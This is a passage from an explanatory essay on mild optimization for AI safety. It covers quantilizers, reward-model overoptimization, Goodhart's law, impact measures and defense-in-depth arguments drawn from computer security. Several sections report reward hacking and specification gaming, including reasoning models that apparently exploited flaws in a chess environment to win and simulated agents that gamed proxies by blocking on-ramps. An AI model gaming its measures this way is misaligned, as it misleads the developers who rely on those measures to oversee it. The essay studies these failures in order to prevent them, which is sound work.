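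The reply is right about what the theorem compares. Compared with using the language model as it is, quantilizing can only add risk from hidden costs, but it comes with a guarantee that an agent trained to maximize the same score lacks.

### Many small choices

The bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes two choices separately, with q = 1/8, can make some pairs of actions 64 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. If only those pairs cause harm, the expected harm can also be 64 times as high, even though each choice stays within its factor-of-eight limit. For n choices the factor is (1/q)ⁿ, which reaches a million after six choices at q = 0.1.

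Designers could assume that harm adds up from one choice to the next. The total would then be at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, but this assumption can hide a disaster that comes from the combination of choices. In an example of Taylor's, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, that AI starts running. The coin would have made each trade half the time, so no single minute looks more than twice as dangerous as chance. A program that quantilized each minute independently would not produce this sequence, but a guarantee that covers only one minute at a time cannot rule it out.

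The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans for all million minutes. This restores the factor of 1/q for the whole period. But a 0.1-quantilizer applies only 3.3 bits of selection, which it would have to spread over a million decisions, so its trades would be little better than coin flips.

Even harms that do add up can become serious when the agent works for a long time. If the 0.1-quantilizer in the car example painted 1,000 cars, it would have about a 63 percent chance of converting all reachable matter at least once, compared with about 10 percent for someone who followed the base distribution.

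### Hidden benefits and the case for imitation

The guarantee also requires that the hidden part of the outcome be a cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when it can be a benefit. Carey splits the true value of a plan into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. The demonstrations are adequate if the hidden part averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will still respect it when demonstrating the task.

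If the hidden part can never be better than some amount b, a quantilizer can count on at least:

expected score − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q

At q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit weakens the guarantee by nine units, because benefits can offset harms in an average and so hide them. Suppose that half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The demonstrations look harmless because the average is zero. But if the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from that half and do 1,000 units of harm every time.

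This may describe the real world fairly well. Small acts can have large and unpredictable consequences, good and bad, that cancel out on average. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of Taylor's design, which behaves poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a capable agent can tell which acts will turn out well by its own score, it can favor those acts, and the consequences no longer cancel out in the way that made ordinary behavior safe.

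Carey's theorems show which strategy has the best guarantee in each case:

| What the hidden part can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating |

If harm is limited, a maximizer's losses are limited too, so it may as well take the best score, unless imitating the demonstrators has the better guarantee. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, any departure from the demonstrations is unsafe in the worst case. An opponent can place a huge harm on a plan that the agent chooses more often than the demonstrators did, and balance it with a huge benefit on a plan it chooses less often.

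Carey also found a weakness in methods that add a reward for imitating humans to the ordinary score and maximize the total. When actions vary continuously, as when setting the angle of a joint, any single action has zero probability under the demonstrations. An agent that settles on one action can therefore suffer an unlimited loss despite the reward for imitation.

The experiments used three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley, but its score rewards being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but its score rewards leaning. The third is a pinball game in which the player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, a trick the designer wants to forbid. Carey trained small neural networks on recordings of human play, using all of the recordings for imitation and only the best-scoring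 ones for the quantilizers. Carey compared both with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score.

The maximizers got high scores in all three games but did badly at the real task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in every game. But a quantilizer did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

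Pinball was the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee, because its hidden part could only be a penalty. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the base distribution, but Carey's agents had to learn from a sample of it. Pinball had 380 recorded games, compared with 3,835 for the hopping game, and the best hundredth of 380 is about four games, which is very little to learn from. A small q therefore weakens the guarantee and leaves less training data.

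### Whether the base distribution already limits impact

MIRI's examples of how a quantilizer stays safe closely resemble examples of low impact. A quantilizer is less likely to reduce cancer rates by increasing some other fatal disease, or to seize control of resources, if people would find those actions bizarre. People rarely do such things because they know the effects would be large and bad. A base distribution made from human behavior therefore contains a good deal of information about impact, and one could argue that the safety credited to the quantilizer comes from this information.

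The car example supports the objection. Suppose no human could convert all reachable matter, so the plan's share of ordinary behavior falls from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion. The 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm then falls from 1,000,011 to about 11. Its score and its value of q haven't changed, so the whole improvement comes from the base distribution.

A quantilizer can also draw from a distribution that has nothing to do with people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) analyzes several decision rules, including a quantilizer whose distribution gives every option the same probability. A drastic option is then as likely as a modest one before the options are ranked. If nine-tenths of all options involved seizing resources, most of the quantilizer's picks would too, unless the ranking happened to place enough of the other options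 in the top fraction q.

So the objection refutes the claim that mild search alone makes a quantilizer safe. It doesn't show that mildness and low impact are the same property, because being unusual is different from having large effects. A head of state's ordinary decisions include declaring war, and a quantilizer trained on those decisions could declare war without doing anything unusual. Conversely, a new, mess-free way to paint a car may be so unusual that a quantilizer almost never finds it, while an impact penalty would favor it.

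Designers can also adjust the two limits separately. Changing q alters how hard the agent selects from the same set of plans, and changing the base distribution alters which plans are common before selection. A quantilizer scored on the task alone belongs in the "mild but not low-impact" cell because its rule guarantees only the first limit. If its base distribution comes from cautious people, it inherits some of their restraint, but nobody has measured how much, and selection can weaken that restraint by up to a factor of 1/q.

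### What mildness costs

Google DeepMind's researchers considered quantilizers and satisficers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of their plans for making advanced AI safe. They accept the reasoning behind mild optimization but expect it to reduce performance significantly, because it limits all of the agent's planning, not just the dangerous part. They therefore don't expect the added safety to justify the lost performance.

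This is a forecast. The same researchers write that most of the methods in that part of the survey have not been tested in frontier systems, and that more experiments are needed to learn how much they reduce performance. The exception they name is a method that limits how far ahead an agent is trained to plan and has an overseer approve its steps. They also note that safety is itself an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent.

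Limiting how hard an agent optimizes gives up nothing worth having if the agent would do worse without the limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it maximizes any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and that specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information. Under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and the danger comes from competence. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can give about what they want, some objective and some level of optimization pressure lead to better results than acting without any information. An agent held to that level does better than both an idle agent and an unrestricted one.

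The theorem proves that such a level exists but gives no method for finding it. It also uses a softer limit than quantilizing, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices differ on average from a starting distribution. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one rare plan becomes much more likely. Raising a plan's chance from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than a hundredth of a bit to the divergence, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100,000.

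Still, as Marklund and colleagues point out, developers often apply the soft limit already, by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning or by stopping the training early. This makes it less plausible that every form of mildness sacrifices too much performance to be practical. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless agree with Google DeepMind that such limits reduce how much value a system can produce. They call reducing the risk without that loss an important open problem, and suggest that an agent might keep learning people's preferences while it works.

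The loss is larger when useful plans are rarer. For a pink car, the 0.1-quantilizer succeeds 96 percent of the time and the maximizer almost always. But suppose the task is to cure cancer, and people would come up with a working plan once in a billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer would find one at most once in 100 million attempts. To have an even chance, a quantilizer would need a q of no more than two in a billion, and its guarantee would then allow at least 500 million times the expected harm of ordinary behavior.

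## What harder search does to imperfect measures in trained models

The case for mild search rests on the assumption that a slightly wrong measure still works when an agent searches lightly but fails when it searches hard. The car example has this pattern, but its numbers are invented. Language models offer better evidence, because developers routinely optimize them against a learned measure of what people like, and researchers can vary how hard they optimize.

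### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four forms, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to language models. In the regressional form, the score is the true value plus random noise, so the highest-scoring answers are partly lucky. In the extremal form, a relation that holds for ordinary answers fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a score based on length keeps rising after that. In the causal form, two things are correlated but one doesn't cause the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the adversarial form, the system manipulates the score on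 purpose.

Noise alone would not justify mild search. Suppose that true value and noise are independent and that both follow a normal distribution around zero. Then:

expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Harder search achieves less than the score suggests, but it never makes the result worse unless the measure also has another kind of error. The plan to hide the pink car is an extremal case, because the impact measure is accurate for both honest paint jobs but not for this rare plan.

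### True reward rises, then falls

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want.

Checking the proxy against human judgments at every step is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

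One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how hard this searches by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones:

search strength = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. This is slightly less than the 10 bits for picking from the best thousandth because the best of 1,000 answers doesn't always fall in the best thousandth.

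Best-of-n sampling is a fairly mild way to search. Each of the n draws has the same chance of producing a given answer, so the method can make that answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

In the experiments, the gold score first rose and then fell as the search got harder. With d as the square root of the search strength in nats, the curve for best-of-n sampling was:

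true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is how fast the reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the gains turn into losses. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. It returns to its starting point at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers, and is negative after that. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors.

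They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tried 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same search strength.

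With reinforcement learning, the true reward also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, but it took far more KL divergence to reach the same gains and losses. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another. Penalizing KL divergence worked much like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspected this result might depend on their settings.

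The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well as the curve, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula.

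Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form because their models were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose. They warned that the curves might break down once models could. Later models sometimes look for ways around a test. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

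### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the search strength in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most:

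σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to prefer one unseen answer over another. So the search can't do better than the best relevant answer in the data, and the expected value of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

Suppose that p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the second term is about 2.6 nats, so picking the best of more than about 34 answers cannot raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the term is 8.7 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 16,000 answers. More data therefore supports harder search, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √ln M by only 1.4.

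Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, too close to √ln M for the tests to distinguish them, but √ln M fit better in the tests for the larger proxies. The trend also held, somewhat less tightly, when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

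The theorem explains why extra search stops helping, but not why it starts to make results worse. To show that their rule is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder can never lower the expected true reward. So in their model, scarce data can make the gains level off, but a decline requires a proxy that uses its data less well, for example by giving high scores to unfamiliar answers without good evidence.

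They also found each peak by looking at the gold score. A developer who had only the proxy would see its score keep rising and would not know where to stop.

### Choosing the number of answers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this choice for a reward model with a known average error. Let ε² be its mean squared error on answers the language model ordinarily gives. Best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it selects is at most nε². The typical error can therefore grow with the square root of n. This is the quantilizer's bound on hidden costs again, with squared error as the cost.

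Harder search also has a benefit, which depends on coverage, or how often the language model already gives good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it with a number C, which is large when good answers are rare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one leaves out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about:

C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at 100 answers, slightly lower at 160, and 1, the worst possible loss, at 10,000.

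An upper bound could be too pessimistic, so Huang and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of language model, reward model and true reward, the loss does grow about as fast as ε√n. They note that it may be impossible to know how many answers can be sampled before the damage begins, especially for an individual prompt.

Inference-time pessimism is a different way of choosing an answer. It draws many answers and sets a threshold on the proxy score. It never picks an answer that scores below the threshold, and the chance of picking any other answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate parameter, β, limits how much more likely any answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is roughly a factor of ten, similar to the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer.

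Once there are enough samples, drawing more improves the estimate of the threshold without making the search harder, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows. In a test on math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy didn't fall. Developers still have to choose a limit, however, and the best β depends on C and ε, which they may not know.

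### When a correlation breaks

Experiments on language-model answers measure a loss of quality, but the answers change nothing in the world. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also studies agents that act over many steps. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary and reasonable way of behaving, and counts a score as a proxy if it correlates with true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. The definition deliberately excludes scores that are unrelated to the goal from the start.

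In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is to reduce everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed comes with shorter commutes. An agent that maximized average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

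They ran similar tests in four other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. In a simulator of diabetes patients, it put the price of insulin ahead of the patients' health. For language-model answers, they used a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one. In a small grid, a robot that had to water tomatoes also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered. The median true rewards over five runs were:

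| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximized without a limit | Proxy with the best penalty for departing from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, the maximizer did worse than the base policy and the limited agent did better. In the traffic simulator, commute times were about 25 times as long under the maximizer as under the base policy, and about half as long under the limited agent. The case for mild search depends on this pattern, in which a usable proxy becomes harmful only when an agent optimizes it without restraint.

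The results do not show how common the pattern is. Three of the settings came from an earlier study of reward hacking, so researchers already knew that those proxies could fail. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the weight for each penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not see.

Penalizing changes in the situations the agent ends up in worked better than penalizing changes in its individual actions. The penalty on actions did little or nothing for the pandemic and insulin agents, because small changes at each step can add up. An insulin agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time may look nearly identical to it, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

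Laidlaw and colleagues also favor the χ² divergence over the KL divergence because it responds more strongly to rare behavior. A rise in a plan's chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, which hardly changes the KL divergence, adds about 1 to the χ² divergence. They prove a guarantee in terms of it. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations, then:

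gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 1.8. If the χ² divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If the divergence is 16, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no improvement. An agent can safely depart further from ordinary behavior when the correlation is higher.

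In any experiment with a gold model, the gold score is itself a proxy for what people want, and at high search strengths it may understate the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on their larger reward model because they had found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

### Errors that testing would miss

Developers could try to test a measure thoroughly before anyone optimizes it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate the measure would have to be. They call a value function catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives the world to the state that people value least, whatever the starting point or optimization method.

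In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and testing guarantees that the agent's values match people's values in all but a small share of them. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong state is enough for a catastrophe. For example, a railroad junction with two switches has four settings. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. An agent could agree about the first three but rate the collision 1, and it will then choose the collision if it optimizes hard enough.

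With 20 switches, there would be about a million settings, and the agent could agree with people about all but one of them. Testers who checked 10,000 settings at random would have a 99 percent chance of missing the error. A maximizer would choose that setting, while a 0.1-quantilizer that started from random settings would choose it about once in 100,000 attempts.

A second model covers worlds that vary continuously. In this model, some catastrophic value function will pass the test however strict it is, as long as the test allows some error. The proof takes people's values and adds a spike at the worst possible state, narrow enough that the resulting function still passes.

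These theorems prove that catastrophic value functions exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point out that the spike is not a natural function for a model to learn, and they expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned under a strict test. The theorems also assume unlimited optimization, which no real system has. Still, the results explain why good performance in tests is weak evidence about a maximizer. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, as a possible way forward.

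### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

If true reward rises and then falls, developers would like to stop at the peak, but Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot locate it in advance. Maier and colleagues rely on other researchers' theorems about the gap between the proxy and the true goal, particularly how often that gap is extremely large compared with how often true value is extremely high.

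Suppose that true value follows a normal distribution and that errors of ten standard deviations or more occur once in a million cases. True value gets that high less than once in 10²³ cases, so almost every plan that scores above ten standard deviations would do so because of an error. These plans would be about average in true value if the errors were unrelated to it, and worse than average if large errors tended to come with low value. In the traffic simulator, for example, blocking the ramps raised the average speed but lengthened people's commutes.

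Optimization can remain useful, become useless or become harmful, depending on how the gap between the proxy and what developers want behaves at its extremes. Developers could know this behavior only if they had an exact description of what they want, and then they would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization that doesn't depend on knowing when optimization stops being useful, such as stopping training early with a margin of safety or restricting the size of the model.

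The theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues' claim that general-purpose systems fall into the harmful case by default is a judgment, based on the many ways a proxy for human preferences can go wrong. It is also hard to choose a margin of safety for their limit without some idea of where the danger starts.

Gao and colleagues predicted the gold score at 60,000 answers from data on 1,000 or fewer, so the effect of more search can be regular enough to forecast. Developers could increase the search in small steps, ask people to judge the results, and stop when the judgments get worse. This is reasonable if the first failures are small and visible. It would not work for the plan to hide the pink car, since people would not notice the failure, or for a plan whose first use does irreversible damage.

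### From reward models to impact measures

The experiments described so far in this section all used a flawed measure of task performance. None optimized against an impact measure, so they support the claim about impact measures only by analogy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a theoretical link between the two. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's score covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. In one example, a system recommends content, and total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the sum of the squares of these four numbers cannot exceed 100.

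Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two attributes at 6, for a total value of 16. No attribute can fall below zero, and the system's score counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting attention toward those two at first raises the total, which could reach 20 with every attribute at 5. But the score is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero, for a total of 14.1. Total value therefore rises and then falls, as in the experiments, even though the score measures revenue and engagement correctly.

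Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any fixed score that omits an attribute, enough optimization will push people's well-being below any given level. They assume that the agent pushes its score toward the highest possible value, that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

The paper then considers an agent that must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. In the example, diversity and well-being stay at 6, and the agent can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Every gain in the score is now a gain in true value, so harder search does no harm. If people also regularly change which attributes the agent may trade off, the system can reach the best possible state.

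This protection requires an impact measure that covers every attribute. Suppose it covers diversity but misses well-being. Holding diversity fixed leaves a smaller problem with three attributes, and the agent's score still omits one of them, so the same theorem applies. A maximizer will sacrifice well-being for revenue. Within this model, then, even a slightly incomplete impact measure fails under unlimited optimization, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough.

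Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only scores that ignore some attributes completely. A simplified score could instead include every attribute but weigh them badly. The third model by Cross and colleagues covers this case with a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently from its owners. The agent will not waste resources, but it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How bad the result can be depends on the worst of the possible outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. An impact measure that included every kind of change but gave some too little weight could fail in the same way.

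The analogy with reward models fits learned impact measures best. A classifier trained on human ratings of impact, as Naiff and Goel suggest, would be built much like a reward model and would probably make similar mistakes about unfamiliar plans. The comparison is weaker for formulas such as relative reachability, whose flaws come from their definitions rather than limited data.

A reward can keep rising as the agent finds more extreme plans, but an impact penalty can't fall below zero, so the most an agent can gain by evading the impact measure is the penalty it would otherwise have received. For the careful paint job in the car example, this is only 0.01. An agent that stopped at a good enough plan would have little reason to pursue such a small gain, but a maximizer hides the car for a total lead of 0.019.

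A direct test would hold a flawed impact measure and its penalty weight fixed, make the agent search harder, and record the actual side effects. In the SafeLife experiments, Wainwright and Eckersley recorded side effects under a flawed penalty, but they varied the penalty's weight, not how hard the agent searched.

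## The security argument for making each part safe on its own

Without a direct test of that kind, designers can't know how hard an agent may search before a particular impact measure breaks. Arbital's article on mild optimization offers a rule for designing under this uncertainty, in two asides that borrow from computer security. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. Designers should aim for an impact measure that would keep people safe even if an agent searched without limit.
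2. They should assume that the measure they end up with has a flaw nobody has found.
3. They should therefore limit how hard the agent searches, so that it puts less pressure on the measure and is less likely to reach the flaw.
4. They should fix every flaw they know about, and not leave one in place because the limit on search would probably cover it.
5. They should treat the limit on search as a fallback and never plan on needing it.

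Designers can try to build a perfect measure while designing everything around it on the assumption that the measure is flawed. The limit on search always operates, but it is still a fallback because the designers' case for safety should not depend on it.

Arbital's standard applies to every part, so a mild agent should also be safe if its impact measure were useless. Neither part meets this standard in the car example. The maximizer with an impact penalty hides the car every time, and the 0.1-quantilizer scored on the task alone converts all reachable matter once in a thousand jobs.

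### Thinking about how things fail

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. He contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail.

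Several readers objected that good engineers also plan for failure. One replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security professionals consider failures that someone causes on purpose.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, a security professional explains that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because something is selecting for the rare inputs that cause failure. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, for example, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. A maximizer with an impact penalty selects in the same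 way, so even without hostility it can find the one plan in a thousand whose impact is measured wrongly.

The dialogue distinguishes this skill from what it calls ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. For example, a programmer worried about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key somewhere else on the disk. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who has found the first two can probably read the whole disk.

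A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The system is then secure even if somebody reads the file, but the designers still protect the file in case the hash has an undiscovered weakness. In the argument about AI, the impact measure corresponds to the hash, and mild search corresponds to the protection around the file.

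OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, shows why designers should fix known flaws that seem harmless. Its developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to steal data with it. A crash shows the code does not work as they believed, so they can't be sure what else it might do. By the same reasoning, an impact score of 0.1 for hiding a pink car should worry designers even if they think that plan is unlikely. The score shows they were wrong about what the measure tracks, and other plans may exploit the same mistake.

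Yudkowsky also writes that an AI system should never run a search that will hurt people if it finds something. A maximizer with an impact penalty runs such a search, and people are safe only if no plan evades the penalty. This rule makes limiting the search look like more than a fallback, because a milder agent does less of the dangerous searching.

### What a second part is worth

If two safety parts each fail 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several parts at once. Let c be the chance of a shared fault, and let s be the chance that a part fails for separate reasons when there is no shared fault. Then:

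chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × s²

If half of each part's failures have a shared cause, c is 0.05. For each part to fail 10 percent of the time in total, s must be about 0.053. Both parts then fail together 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3 percent of the time, more than five times the 1 percent rate if their failures were independent.

Designers can lose about as much safety by relaxing their standards for one part because the other exists. If they let the first part's failure rate rise to 50 percent and the second part still fails 10 percent of the time, both fail together 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent of the time, even if the failures are fully independent.

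| Situation | First part fails | Second part fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Half of the failures have a shared cause | 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Designers relax the first part; independent parts | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Designers relax the first part; 5% chance of a shared fault | 50% | 10% | 7.4% |

When failures overlap this much, improving one part barely lowers the joint failure rate. In the second row, removing all of the second part's separate failures would lower that rate only from 5.3 to 5 percent. Halving the chance of a shared fault would lower it to 3.1 percent, even if each part still failed 10 percent of the time.

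The model simplifies how an impact measure and a limit on search work together. Mild search makes the measure less likely to fail, so the two safeguards are not independent, and designers who loosen the limit weaken both. The percentages also stand for degrees of confidence, since nobody can build a powerful agent many times and count how often it causes a disaster.

### Programs that failed together

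Software engineers faced an earlier version of this problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output is used. With three versions, one can fail without harm. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version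 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and each time the same Irvine program failed too. If failures were independent, that pair would be expected to fail together less than once.

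About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification had caused such mistakes.

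The experiment covered one small problem, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that the method never works. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

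An impact measure and a limit on search should share fewer mistakes than 27 attempts at the same program, because they do different jobs. But if the same people design both, both may miss a kind of plan that those people failed to imagine. Testing is unlikely to settle how independent the two parts are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. For example, if each part failed once in 100,000 uses and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in ten billion uses, far more than anyone could test.

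### Techniques that share failures

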